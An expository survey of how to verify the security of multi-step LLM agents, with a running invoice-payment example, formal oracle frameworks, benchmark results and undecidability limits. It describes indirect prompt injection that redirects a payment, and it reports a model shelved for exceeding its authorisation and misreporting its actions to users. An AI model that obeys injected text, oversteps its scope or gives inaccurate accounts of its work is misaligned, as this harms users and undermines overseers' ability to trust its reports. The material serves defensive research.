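# Formal and learned verification of security properties in LLM agents that carry out multi-step tasks

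## Agents, traces and what it means to verify them

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on a large amount of text to generate text. An LLM agent is a language model that can call software tools to search a database, read a mailbox, run code or move money. Agents make mistakes, as chatbots do, but an agent's mistake can empty an account or delete files. Researchers have therefore begun to ask how to verify an agent, which means establishing that its actions during a task are secure.

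Researchers use two different sets of methods to verify agents. Formal verification proves that a system's behaviour satisfies a precisely written requirement. Machine learning supplies trained models that judge behaviour correctly much of the time. Practical systems often mix the two, which makes it hard to say what the proof covers. A proof about a rule protects the user only if the rule was right, and a language model or a hurried person may have written it. The hardest property to verify is task alignment, which is roughly whether a run as a whole pursues the objective the user authorized.

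### How an agent works

The term "agent" has no settled definition. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes an agent as a system that uses external tools to carry out goal-directed tasks for a user. In practice, an agent runs in a loop. The user writes a request. The model reads it, along with a description of the available tools, and produces a tool call, which names a tool and gives its arguments. Ordinary software around the model, the *harness*, executes the call and adds the result, the *observation*, to the text that the model reads next. This repeats until the model writes a closing message to the user instead of another call.

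Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, put the loop into notation. Let p be the user's request, Tr the record of the run so far, M the agent's memory (standing instructions, preferences and summaries from earlier sessions) and f the model. The action at step t is then

aₜ ~ f( · | p, Trₜ₋₁, Mₜ)

where the sign ~ means that the model samples the action from a probability distribution, so that the same request with the same history can lead to a different call on another day. The environment, meaning the mailbox, the bank and whatever else the tools touch, moves to a new state E and returns an observation:

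(Eₜ, obsₜ) = h(Eₜ₋₁, aₜ)

The harness appends the pair (aₜ, obsₜ) to the record and the loop starts again. The finished record, ⟨(a₁, obs₁), …, (aₙ, obsₙ)⟩, is the *trace* of the run (Siu and colleagues call it the trajectory).

A trace records which calls the agent made, in what order, with which arguments, and what came back, but not why the agent made them. The request, the memory and every observation reach the model as text, and nothing in the trace marks which sentence of that text led to which call. Much of the difficulty in verifying agents starts here because, as Siu and colleagues point out, one has to infer that link from the workings of a neural network.

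### An invoice to pay

Suppose a user has an agent with three tools, `read_inbox`, `get_transactions` and `send_money`, and asks it to pay this month's invoice from a supplier. If the task goes well, the trace looks like this.

| Step | Action | Observation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `read_inbox()` | An email from the supplier with an invoice for 1,200 euros, payable to an account ending in 4417 |
| 2 | `get_transactions()` | Earlier monthly payments to the account ending in 4417, none yet this month |
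| 3 | `send_money(account ending in 4417, 1,200)` | Confirmation from the bank |
| 4 | Message to the user: the invoice is paid | None |

In a variation, the *redirected payment*, the inbox also holds an email from an attacker posing as the supplier. The attacker claims that the supplier has changed banks and tells whoever handles the invoice to use a new account, and the agent sends the 1,200 euros there. The email contains an indirect prompt injection, meaning instructions that someone other than the user has placed in content the agent reads.

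In the *new supplier* case, there is no attack and the agent should pay the invoice. The user hired the supplier last week, the invoice is genuine, and `get_transactions` returns no earlier payment because none has been made.

The *annual contract* has no attacker either. Below the invoice, the supplier's email offers a year's service at a discount, which the customer accepts by paying the annual fee in advance. The agent pays the invoice, then calls `send_money` again to pay the annual fee. The supplier is legitimate and the account is correct, but the agent has entered into a contract that the user never mentioned. This is *task drift*, an agent's movement towards an objective the user did not authorize, whether or not an attacker causes it.

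The redirected payment is hard to tell apart from the payment to the new supplier. In both, the agent reads an account number in an email and sends money to an account with no history. The two calls could be identical, including the amount. They differ in who wrote the email and whom the user meant to pay. Siu and colleagues base their whole framework on this point. They treat security as a relation between an action and its context, so inspecting the call alone cannot establish whether it is a violation.

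Taking away the agent's tools would prevent the bad outcomes, but it would also prevent the agent from doing its task. The Frontier Model Forum describes a proposal that no agent should combine access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. The invoice agent needs all three, because it reads a private inbox that strangers can write to and sends payments to someone else's bank account. So somebody has to check what the agent does with them.

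### A model that overstepped

Conduct like that in the annual contract example was a large part of why OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, an update to its most advanced model. OpenAI confirmed the decision on 28 September 2026 (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that in OpenAI's internal tests the model sometimes continued a task without asking for permission, used external tools when that was unsafe, and gave users inaccurate accounts of what it had done.

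OpenAI had also made the model less inclined to stop before finishing a job. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that Jain said it remains difficult to balance pushing through obstacles with staying in scope. The two conflict because an agent that gives up at the first obstacle rarely gets as far as an unauthorized step.

It is not clear how often the model overstepped. It did worse than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, in two safety evaluations, according to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, but the original report in The Wall Street Journal did not name the evaluations. OpenAI had tested whether models go beyond their intended scope when a task is difficult or impossible. Its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gave a rate of 0% for that model, against 48% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol without its production safeguards. Within the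 month, the update to GPT-6 Astra went beyond its intended scope. The 0% rate applies only to the situations and model version tested, and OpenAI evidently did not assume that it would carry over.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026, nearly two months after it held back GPT-6.1, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). According to the safety document OpenAI published with it, which the newsletter writer thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. The reporting problem therefore persists, and anyone who checks an agent should check the record that the harness keeps, since the agent's closing message may omit an important step.

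GPT-5.6 has shown similar behavior to GPT-6.1. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 reports that in coding tasks it was more likely than GPT-5.5 to take actions the user had not asked for, though at low absolute rates.

### Specifications, monitors and learned verifiers

Verifying a trace means checking it against a *specification*, a precise statement of which traces are permitted. The specification is written in a language with a formal semantics, which gives a definite answer for any given trace. In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a survey of 38 studies, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) write specifications in temporal logic, which adds notions such as "always", "before" and "until" to ordinary logic. They interpret the formulas over finite traces because a run ends.

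One simple rule for the invoice agent is that it may send money only to an account already in the list of past transactions. A developer can enforce this rule with a *runtime monitor*, a program outside the model that compares each proposed action with the specification and the trace so far. When the agent proposes a payment, the monitor looks for the account number in the list and blocks the call if it is missing.

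A verifier is *sound* if it never passes a violation of its specification. It is *complete* if it never blocks behaviour that its specification permits. The monitor just described is both, provided that the transaction list is accurate and every payment goes through the monitor. Run it on the variants:

- It blocks the redirected payment, since the attacker's account has no history.
- It also blocks the new supplier, whom the user wants to pay.
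- It passes the annual contract, because the money goes to a familiar account.

Only one of these decisions is what the user would have wanted, yet the monitor made no error, because the rule forbids paying new suppliers and permits paying old ones twice. Soundness and completeness describe how a verifier relates to a specification, not to what the user wants. Somebody had to assume that "known account" was a good stand-in for "payment the user authorized", and the proof does not test that assumption.

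(Each property is also trivial to obtain without the other. A verifier that blocks everything is sound, and a verifier that passes everything is complete. This is why Dantas and colleagues measure success by the safe success rate, the share of tasks that an agent completes correctly with no violation of the specification. The verifier that blocks everything scores zero on any task that needs an action.)

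A *learned verifier* is a trained model, often another LLM with suitable instructions, that reads the request and the trace and judges whether an action or a whole run is acceptable. Nobody has to define an acceptable payment in advance. The verifier might well detect that a request to pay one invoice does not cover a year's contract, and it might accept the new supplier. But it comes with no guarantee, so one can only test it on examples and measure how often it misses violations and how often it flags benign runs or actions (the false alarm rate). Those results describe only the examples, and an attacker can write an email unlike any of them. The verifier may also have to read that email, which could mislead it.

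The Frontier Model Forum makes a similar distinction between deterministic and probabilistic controls. It advises against relying on detection alone, but acknowledges that deterministic controls alone may not balance security against usefulness. Dantas and colleagues found no approach that was sound, complete and scalable, used a specification faithful to what people meant, and kept the agent useful. Their search closed in May 2026, and a single reviewer did the initial screening, so they may have missed work.

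### When to check

A verifier can do its work before a run, before each action, or after the run has ended.

Checking *before a run* means examining a plan. If the harness makes the agent write out its whole sequence of calls first, and then holds it to that sequence, a verifier can reject a bad plan before the agent acts. A plan with exactly one `send_money` call already rules out the annual contract. But much of the information that matters is not available yet. The agent learns the account number only when it reads the inbox, so a plan can at best contain "pay the account in the supplier's email", which describes both the honest payment and the redirected one. A plan gives even less protection if the agent may revise it during the run.

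A runtime monitor checks the trace *before each action*, though a learned verifier can also do this. The harness is the natural place for the check because all tool calls go through it. When the agent proposes a payment, the account number is already in the trace and the money has not yet left, so this is the last moment at which a refusal prevents the harm. Siu and colleagues argue that the check has to happen at every step, because the context keeps changing and an early violation contaminates later steps. For example, if the agent accepts the false change of bank at step 1, a later payment can look consistent with the trace.

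The verifier has only the trace so far, and actions that are harmless one at a time can add up to a violation, as when an agent pays an annual fee in instalments that each fall below a spending limit. Siu and colleagues also assume that each action finishes before the next begins, which is not true when several agents work in parallel. A person can approve each payment instead of the verifier, and the Frontier Model Forum recommends such confirmation for high-stakes or irreversible actions. It also warns that people click through these requests without reading them, which leaves only an illusion of oversight. A guarantee such as "no payment without approval" therefore depends on how carefully the user reads each request.

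Checking *after a run* is the easiest to do well, since the verifier has the complete trace and no one is waiting for the result. It cannot reverse the 1,200-euro payment, but it can help people find out what went wrong, repair the rule or withdraw the agent before the next run. A check at the end of the run still comes before the harm if the system delays the effects of the agent's actions, for example if the bank holds payments until evening or the agent works on a copy of the files that someone merges later.

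### Two benchmarks

Much of the evidence on verifiers comes from simulated tasks, and two collections of these tasks appear often. AgentDojo, which researchers at ETH Zurich introduced in 2024, measures resistance to prompt injection. It gives an agent ordinary errands in simulated settings, such as an office workspace and a bank, and places an attacker's instructions in the data that the tools return. It scores separately whether the agent completed the user's errand and whether the attacker got what they wanted, so it suits cases like the redirected payment.

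The benchmark tau-bench (τ-bench), which the company Sierra published in 2024, has no attacker. The agent handles customer service for a shop or an airline under a written policy, talks to a customer simulated by another language model, and uses tools that change orders and bookings. The benchmark scores a run mainly by comparing the final state of the database with the correct one, so an agent can skip a policy step that doesn't change the database, such as asking the customer to confirm, without lowering its score.

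## What task alignment means and which parts of it can be stated formally

AgentDojo's designers wrote both the user's tasks and the attacker's instructions, so they know which payments count as attacks. A verifier checking a live run lacks this information and can rarely infer it from the action alone. *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that one coauthor manually checked all 45 injection tasks in AgentDojo and WASP, a benchmark for agents that use websites, and found for each task an ordinary situation in which a user would ask for the same thing. For example, one AgentDojo attacker wants the agent to change the recipient of a recurring payment, but a tenant whose landlord has changed banks would request the same change. One person's judgment of what is plausible is a loose standard, but a single innocent explanation is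 enough to show that an action is not a violation in itself.

The March 2026 framework by Siu and colleagues, which supplied the notation for the agent loop, had already defined security with reference to an action's context. Task alignment is one of its four properties.

### Five oracle functions and four properties

The framework classifies each proposed action aₜ as secure or insecure in a context Cₜ. The context includes the request, the trace so far and the agent's memory. It also includes S_auth, the set of sources that may give the agent instructions at that moment, and R, a list of permitted data flows written as (source, destination) pairs. For the invoice agent, S_auth contains only the user. R contains the pair (inbox, bank), because an account number from an email has to reach the bank.

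The other ingredients are *oracle functions*, idealized functions that return the correct answer to a question that a real verifier can only approximate.

- H_p maps the request to the objective o₀ that the user authorized, here "pay this month's invoice from this supplier".
- H_Tr takes the trace so far and o₀, and returns 1 if the trace is consistent with pursuing o₀ and 0 if it is not.
- H_a takes the proposed action, the trace so far and o₀, and returns 1 if the action serves o₀ and 0 if it does not.
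- I, *instruction attribution*, returns the pieces of text that acted as instructions for the action. They can come from the request, the memory or an observation.
- L, *source attribution*, maps each piece of text to its sources, such as the user, the supplier or the agent itself.

The predicate secure(aₜ, Cₜ) is true exactly when four conditions hold:

1. **Task alignment:** o₀ ∈ O and H_Tr(Trₜ₋₁, o₀) = 1, where O is the space of objectives that the agent may pursue at all. (Building a weapon lies outside it.)
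2. **Action alignment:** H_a(aₜ, Trₜ₋₁, o₀) = 1.
3. **Source authorization:** for every instruction x in I(aₜ, f, Mₜ, p, Trₜ₋₁) and every source s in L(x), either s ∈ S_auth or H_a(aₜ, Trₜ₋₁, o₀) = 1.
4. **Data isolation:** for every source s of the data in the call and every destination s′ of the call, (s, s′) ∈ R.

### The predicate applied to the invoice

The table evaluates the decisive payment in each version of the story. For the annual contract, this is the second call to `send_money`.

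| Condition | Honest invoice | Redirected payment | New supplier | Annual contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task alignment | Holds | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| Action alignment | Holds | Fails | Holds | Fails |
| Source authorization | Holds, because H_a = 1 | Fails | Holds, because H_a = 1 | Fails if the offer counts as an instruction |
| Data isolation | Holds | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| Secure? | Yes | No | Yes | No |

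In the honest run, the agent takes the account and the amount from the supplier's email. The supplier is not in S_auth, but the payment still satisfies the source condition because it serves the request. The same goes for the new supplier. Data isolation holds throughout because R treats the inbox as one source, whoever wrote the email.

The annual contract passes the task condition because H_Tr evaluates only the trace before the proposed action, and up to that point the agent has done what the user asked. The condition therefore detects the drift one step late. Once the contract is part of the trace, the condition should fail for every later action, presumably even an attempt to cancel the contract, because the trace contains an episode that did not serve the request.

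The predicate matches what the user wanted in all four cases, whereas the rule about known accounts got two wrong. But the entries in the action row rely on facts from the story, such as the second email being a forgery, while H_a receives only the action, the trace and the objective. Suppose the supplier really had changed banks and had sent an email identical to the attacker's. Unless the mail tool records a verified sender, the two traces are the same, so H_a returns the same value for both and is wrong in one case. The cases differ in who wrote the email, which L and the source condition must address.

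### A source condition with no effect

The source condition cannot help because, as written, it never changes the predicate's result. An instruction from an unauthenticated source satisfies it as long as the action serves the user's objective, which the action condition already requires. Together, the two conditions have the form "A and (B or A)", which is equivalent to "A". The source condition could therefore be removed, along with S_auth and the function I, which no other condition uses.

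This follows from the published formula but contradicts the text around it. Siu and colleagues criticize defenses that cannot distinguish two cases that differ only in who is authenticated, but their own predicate cannot distinguish them either. In another of their examples, a user asks a cooking assistant to order ingredients for dinner, and the agent obeys an instruction on the recipe page to "use payment method ending in 9876". They call this a violation even though H_Tr = 1 and H_a = 1, because only the user should decide how to pay. With those values, however, the formula classifies the purchase as secure, provided that R permits the data flow.

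R cannot replace the source condition, because R only pairs sources with destinations. The ingredient list and the payment instruction both go from the recipe page to the shop, so forbidding that flow to block the instruction would also block the list, and the agent could not do the shopping.

A user who tells the agent to follow a recipe wants it to obey text that a stranger wrote, such as "bake at 350°F". Without the exception, the condition would forbid this, and it would also forbid acting on the honest invoice. But the exception permits the whole action even when the user has delegated only some of the decisions in it.

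Later versions do not repair the formula. The abstract on the website of ICLR, a machine learning conference, only renames the property "authorized instruction following". The position paper by Siu and colleagues, from July 2026, drops the exception and states the properties only in words. Under its definition, the agent commits a violation when it acts on a command from a source that the deployer has not authorized. An invoice is a demand for money from someone other than the user, so on a strict reading the honest payment is a violation again if an invoice counts as a "command".

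The July paper also changes action alignment. In the March formula, an action has to serve o₀, the objective that the user authorized. In the July paper, it has to serve whatever objective the agent is currently pursuing, so a hijacked agent's actions can pass this check, and the failure shows up under task alignment. The July paper's help-desk example is inconsistent with this definition. In the example, a forged log entry leads the agent to adopt the plan of giving a user called Bob administrator rights. The command that grants the rights serves that plan, but the paper counts it as a failure of action alignment because it does not serve the original investigation. The March definition is more useful for a runtime monitor because it gives the monitor one fixed objective to compare every action with.

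### What a repaired condition needs

A working source condition has to specify which decisions the user has delegated, and to whom. It could require that, for every instruction x that led to the action and every source s of x, either s ∈ S_auth or the request allows s to determine whatever x determined. Under this condition, the recipe page may determine the ingredients but not the payment method, and the supplier may set the amount on the invoice, but the attacker may not set anything.

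*Right Tool, Wrong Parameters* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) defines a relation of this kind, in which A_T(r, f) = 1 if source r may support fact f under the user's task T. A fact might be the amount due or the payee's account. Their system, AuthorityFlow, works out which facts each argument of a tool call depends on. An argument passes only if text in the trace supports each of those facts and every source of that text has authority over the fact. The system fixes the relation before it examines the proposed arguments, and a claim of authority in an email does not give the email any. The paper's opening example is essentially the redirected payment, in which the payee record is unchanged but the agent sends the money to an account that the attacker supplied.

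AuthorityFlow was tested on 144 tasks built on AgentDojo. With Qwen3.6-27B as the agent's model and no defense, the attacker's value ended up in an executed call in 93.06% of cases. AuthorityFlow cut this to 9.03%. With no attacker present, the agent completed 82.64% of the tasks, compared with 90.28% without the defense. Under attack, it completed only 27.08%, because blocking a bad payment leaves the invoice unpaid. Adding a step that repairs the argument raised this to 58.33%. Because AuthorityFlow relies on an auxiliary language model, these are measured rates and don't guarantee that it will stop future attacks.

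A rule about sources also depends on how finely the system labels them. *ToolFence* (2026) instructs a judge model to accept a value that comes from the source the user named, and never to treat untrusted content as permission for a new target. This rule is right for the new supplier, whose account number appears in the invoice the user asked the agent to pay. But the evidence labels in ToolFence's template distinguish only between the user, a named tool and the model. The genuine invoice and the forged email both come from `read_inbox`, so they would carry the same label.

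Labels also have to stay with data when it is copied. If the agent saves the attacker's account number to an address book and reads it back a few steps later, the number seems to come from the user's own records. *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* (2026) deals with this by keeping two records, one of the outside text that first prompted an action and one of the evidence that earlier authorized calls produced. A value that reappears in the evidence keeps its original source.

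H_a would still be necessary even if the source condition were repaired. *Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Ameur, Mendes and Bouzefrane, 2026) studies values that come from a trusted source but are wrong. For example, a user says "Send the Q3 summary to my manager", and the agent picks the legal team's address from the trusted company directory, with no attacker involved. In 50 such cases, a check of provenance alone blocked none. The paper's system, IntentFlow, blocked all 50 because it also compares each sensitive argument, such as a recipient or file path, with what the user authorized.

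### Records, inferences and judgements

A verifier could get some parts of the predicate from records. The harness stores the request and the trace, a login system establishes who is authenticated, and an administrator can write down which data flows R permits. These records may contain mistakes, but a program can look them up and a person can audit them.

The trace does not show which text caused an action, so a verifier has to infer it. Siu and colleagues describe instruction attribution as an open problem in interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks. Current methods give only coarse approximations. Source attribution is easier at first, since the harness records which tool returned which text. But once the model has condensed three emails into one sentence, the verifier has to infer the sources of that sentence too.

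The framework treats any input that caused an action as an instruction, though the paper acknowledges that influence comes in degrees while the value of I is only yes or no. In one of the paper's examples, a cooking agent puts a skillet in the shopping cart because the recipe recommends a particular brand of pan. The paper classifies this as drift because no outside source commanded the purchase. But the recommendation did cause it, and the framework defines indirect prompt injection as an unauthenticated source causing an action that does not serve the request. By that definition, the skillet case would qualify, as would the supplier's honest offer of an annual contract.

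Other parts require judgements of meaning: what the request asks for (H_p), whether an action or a whole trace serves it (H_a and H_Tr), and which objectives belong in O. Logs don't contain these answers. For example, suppose the invoice is due today and the bank offers an instant transfer for a fee of three euros. Two sensible people could disagree about whether accepting the fee serves the request, and the user may never have thought about it.

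The predicate is formal all the same. It has an exact syntax, and once someone supplies the values of the oracles, a few lines of code can compute the result. But if an LLM judge stands in for H_a and wrongly returns 1 for the annual fee, those few lines will correctly compute "secure". Any proof about the predicate has the form "if the oracles are right, then…". (Whether a program could compute such oracles even in principle is a separate question, about decidability.)

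IntentFlow gives such a conditional proof for a working system. Ameur and colleagues define an argument as safe if the user's intent authorizes its value and its provenance is allowed for that kind of argument. They prove that the stricter configurations of their system never allow a call with an unsafe sensitive argument. The proof follows from the construction of the algorithm, and they state that it holds only to the extent that the extraction of intent, the provenance labels and several other components are correct. Their prototype counts most values as authorized if they appear verbatim in the request, so a message can go to `ager@company.com` when the user wrote `manager@company.com` without violating the theorem, because the wrong address meets the definition of safe.

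The paper's main experiments gave the system the correct intent from the benchmark. Replacing it with intent that a small language model extracted from the requests changed none of 400 decisions. The paper concludes only that the benchmark does not test the extraction step very hard.

Even perfect oracles could miss a violation that builds up over several individually harmless steps. In an example from Siu and colleagues, an agent copies a sensitive file into a code repository and later gives everyone on the machine access to the repository, and H_a = 1 for both actions. The four properties come from an analysis of 87 papers on known attacks and defenses, and Siu and colleagues do not claim that the list is complete.

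### Refining a task and drifting from it

In the running example, the user asked only for a payment, but the agent also looked up the transaction history, which is acceptable. Agents routinely add steps that the request doesn't mention, and H_Tr has to accept the useful ones while rejecting those that drift from the task.

In their position paper, Siu and colleagues distinguish refining a task from drifting away from it by whether the governing objective stays the same. An agent that is fixing a bug in a login system and also updates a related security library is refining its task. If it starts to speed up unrelated database queries, it has drifted. A support agent investigating why one user cannot log in may look up the flags on that account, but it may not rewrite the password rules for the whole organization, even if it has correctly identified them as the cause. A new objective needs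 the user's approval, however good the reason for it, so a step that would otherwise be drift can become part of the task once the user approves.

The test is hard to apply consistently. The March framework and the July paper come from the same core group but classify two very similar purchases differently. The March framework calls the skillet task drift. In the July paper, a shopping agent with a weekly grocery budget orders an expensive blender, and the paper treats the objective as intact and only that action as wrong. The group acknowledges that the boundary depends on inferring what the agent is trying to do. The label matters little for a monitor that has to stop a purchase, since either failure makes the action insecure under the March formula. It matters more to whoever decides afterwards whether to block one tool or withdraw the agent.

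*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) gives two reasons why asking the user for a complete list of permitted actions does not remove the need for judgement. First, new subgoals emerge during a run as the agent learns things that neither it nor the user knew at the start. Second, many permissions depend on meaning. For example, whether it is safe to delete all the temporary files in a project depends on how that user works, which a list of forbidden commands does not capture. The user of the invoice agent could not have listed the new supplier's account number without first reading the invoice, which is the job they wanted to hand over.

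A request can also grant too much authority. "Read the file and follow its instructions" authorizes any instruction in the file, including those an attacker has added.

### Two ways to supply the missing intent

A model can infer what the user meant, which is appealing because the user has nothing more to do. A learned verifier may approximate H_a directly, or a model may first turn the request into a structured record. IntentFlow produces such a record, an "intent contract" that lists items such as the authorized action, recipients and files.

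Wang, Li and Tian object that the user's request is often too vague to serve as a standard and omits some of what the verifier needs to know. Better models will not solve this, because they still cannot read a preference that nobody expressed. Wang, Li and Tian cite an experiment on software tasks in which agents that could ask for clarification improved their success by up to 74% over agents that could not. They also warn that an attacker could mislead the verifier too, but this risk depends on the design. IntentFlow's extractor receives only the user's request, so a malicious email never reaches it.

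The alternative is for users to state their intent. They can write policies, set boundaries such as the folders an agent may open, and approve individual actions during a run. Of the 21 agent products that Wang, Li and Tian examined in April 2026, 14 offered policies, 16 offered boundaries and 15 asked for approvals. None used a model to check actions against the request in the way the research literature proposes. Wang, Li and Tian take this as large-scale confirmation that human participation is more reliable, but the evidence is weaker than that because they worked from public documentation and did not measure how many attacks these features stop. A company might also prefer a permission dialog because it is easy to build and moves the responsibility to the user.

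Having users set explicit boundaries for an agent has drawbacks. A request to refactor one module of a program can trigger dozens of approval prompts. Users respond by clicking "always allow", so their boundaries only ever widen. Formal policy languages are too difficult for most people, so products let users write policies in ordinary language. The agent then interprets these policies itself, which means a model is again inferring the user's intent.

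Approval also works better for some violations than for others. If asked, the user of the invoice agent would probably refuse to pay a year's fee in advance and would happily approve the payment to the new supplier. But a prompt to send 1,200 euros to the supplier's new account looks correct to a user who expects an invoice for that amount. Approval can stand in for H_a because the user knows what they want better than any model does, but it can't stand in for L because the user doesn't know who wrote the email.

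The two approaches work well together if the model handles the clear cases and the user handles the rest. Ameur and colleagues tested this on 30 attacks and 30 harmless requests that involved the address of a database or web service. When IntentFlow blocked everything it could not resolve, it stopped every attack but completed 14 of the harmless requests. When it asked the user about the unresolved cases instead, it still stopped every attack and completed 28 of the harmless requests. These figures assume a user who always gives the right answer.

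## What can be decided about a program, a trace and a user's intent

One rule for the invoice agent is that it may send money only to an account in its list of past transactions. "Verifying" this rule can mean checking whether the agent will obey it whatever its inbox contains, whether the agent obeyed it in a particular run, or whether it matches what the user wanted. No general method can predict what an arbitrary program will do on every input, but a few lines of code can check a single run. Whether the rule matches the user's wishes becomes a mathematical question only once someone has written those wishes down.

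### Predicting what a program will do

A yes-or-no question about programs is *decidable* if a single algorithm stops and gives the right answer for every program. Rice's theorem (1953) shows that nearly every question about a program's behaviour is undecidable. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) states the theorem as follows. If at least one function that programs compute has a property P and at least one lacks it, then no algorithm can decide, for an arbitrary program, whether the function it computes has P. The theorem applies only to behaviour, so it does not cover questions such as whether a program's description has at most 100 states, which an algorithm can decide by counting them.

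The proof uses the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program will eventually stop. Alan Turing showed that no algorithm can do this for every program. (If an algorithm D could, we could write a program P that runs D on P's own code, loops forever if D predicts that P will stop, and stops if D predicts that P will loop. D would then be wrong about P.) For any program M, we can build another that runs M internally and, if M ever stops, performs a forbidden act such as paying a stranger. The new program is safe exactly when M never stops, so a verifier that could always tell safe programs from unsafe ones would solve the halting problem.

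Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, describes this construction as "solve this puzzle, then open the safe". For example, a program might search the even numbers from 4 upwards for one that is not the sum of two primes, and pay the stranger if it finds one. This program is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, and nobody has proved or refuted the conjecture.

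Pérez-Acle's paper considers a gatekeeper that judges programs submitted by an AI assistant. The gatekeeper may read and run each program, but every verdict needs a certificate, a finite piece of evidence that a computer can check in finite time. For a prohibition such as "never open the safe", the gatekeeper can confirm every violation, because the number of steps after which the safe opens is a certificate. It cannot confirm every case of compliance. If it could, it could also confirm the lack of a solution for every unsolvable puzzle, which is impossible.

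Confidentiality requires a program to publish the same output whatever the value of a secret. The gatekeeper cannot confirm every violation of this requirement or every case of compliance. Two runs with different secrets may agree so far and differ later, so their agreement does not prove compliance. If one run has published a value and the other has published nothing yet, the second may just be slow, so this does not prove a leak. These limits assume an observer who cannot measure time or distinguish a slow program from a stopped one. They also apply to the requirement that every customer eventually gets an answer, because a customer who is still waiting may get one later, and there is always another customer to check.

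Adding more rules to a certifier does not let it approve every safe program. Given any certifier that never approves an unsafe program, Pérez-Acle constructs a program that searches for its own certificate of safety and takes a prohibited action, opening a vault, if it finds one. The certifier can never approve this program, because approval would lead the program to open the vault. The program therefore never finds a certificate and is safe. It is only slightly longer than the certifier.

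A time limit makes all three requirements decidable. If only the first T steps count, the gatekeeper can run the program for T steps and see whether it meets them. But a checker that is always right must run for close to T steps on some programs. The proof uses a program that runs the checker on its own code and then does the opposite of what the checker predicted, so any verdict that arrives early is wrong. In a simulation with eight checkers and limits of up to 1,024 steps, only the checker that ran programs to the limit was right about the program written against it. Real computers have finite memory, which makes every question about them decidable in principle, but a machine with m bits of memory has 2ᵐ states, and the worst-case computation needed for checking grows accordingly.

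All these counterexamples are designed to defeat a checker. To find out how often the problem arises otherwise, Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs of 4 to 24 instructions. About 1.6% were unsafe. Among the unsafe programs with 24 instructions, a test that watched for 8 steps missed 30.2%, and a test that watched for 32 steps missed 0.2%. With 128 steps or more, the test missed none at any length. (For confidentiality, one kind of error persisted however long the test ran. It wrongly flagged up to 0.37% of the compliant programs, because they published the same endless sequence at different speeds in the two runs.)

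Pérez-Acle concludes that the obstacle arises in adversarial cases rather than typical ones. Random instructions are a poor model of code that an agent writes for a purpose, so the percentages do not carry over to agents. The conclusion still helps distinguish honest mistakes from attacks, because an agent's mistake is unlikely to be hidden behind a hard puzzle, while an attacker can deliberately hide a flaw that way.

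### Admitting less, or building differently

A gatekeeper rarely needs a verdict on every program. Pérez-Acle's admission theorem distinguishes the set O of programs that the gatekeeper must admit from the set P of programs that it may admit. The gatekeeper does its job if the set A that it actually admits satisfies

O ⊆ A ⊆ P

A gatekeeper that always reaches a verdict can achieve this exactly when some decidable set A fits between O and P. If the gatekeeper may keep some programs waiting forever, A need only be a set whose members it can confirm. In Linux, for example, a verifier checks eBPF programs, which extend the kernel. It admits the programs it can prove safe and rejects the rest, including some that are safe.

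For the invoice agent, A might contain only plans with a fixed number of steps and a single payment to an account copied from the transaction list. Software can recognise such plans by their form. A would exclude the plan to pay a new supplier, so this works only if the agent never has to pay one. Simple lists can also become more restrictive as systems grow. In exhaustive tests on small finite systems, the simplest safe list covered 71.9% of the permitted systems with three states but only 47.3% of those with five.

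Melo, Máximo and colleagues reply that engineers do not have to verify arbitrary programs, because they can choose which programs to build (*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, 2024 preprint; article published in 2025). If they start from components with a proven property and combine them only in ways that preserve it, every system they build will have that property.

Melo and colleagues' main example is a system that always halts. One pass through a neural network takes a fixed number of operations, so it always ends. A *judge function* can then examine the output and replace it with a harmless default if it is unacceptable. An agent, however, runs the model in a loop that might never end, so they propose a counter that forces the loop to stop.

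Melo and colleagues also claim that guaranteed halting makes other properties decidable. This is true if inputs have a fixed maximum length, since one could in principle try them all, but not in general. Pérez-Acle's counterexample is a program that, on input n, searches for a solution to a puzzle for n steps and misbehaves only if it has found one by then. The program halts on every input, yet deciding whether it ever misbehaves is as hard as the halting problem.

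Gumbau Mezquita objects that a proof about one finite system does not extend to what the system becomes after modifying itself. This is a serious objection to a proof about the model, but it has less force against a proof about the judge function and the counter, which work the same way whatever model they surround, provided that the agent cannot alter them. The judge function is the weaker of the two. Melo and colleagues take it as given and acknowledge that defining it is the main practical difficulty.

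### What a trace can settle

Checking a recorded trace avoids the halting problem because the trace is a finite list of actions from a run that has already ended. If the specification is a computable test on such lists, a program can decide whether the trace satisfies it. Monitoring is harder because the monitor has to decide during the run, and what it can decide depends on the kind of requirement.

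A *trace property* is a requirement that each trace satisfies or violates on its own, regardless of what the system does in other runs. Computer scientists divide trace properties into safety and liveness, following definitions by Leslie Lamport, Bowen Alpern and Fred Schneider. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, use an equivalent version:

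- P is a *safety property* if every trace that violates P has a finite prefix σ such that every trace beginning with σ also violates P.
- P is a *liveness property* if every finite trace has some continuation that satisfies P.

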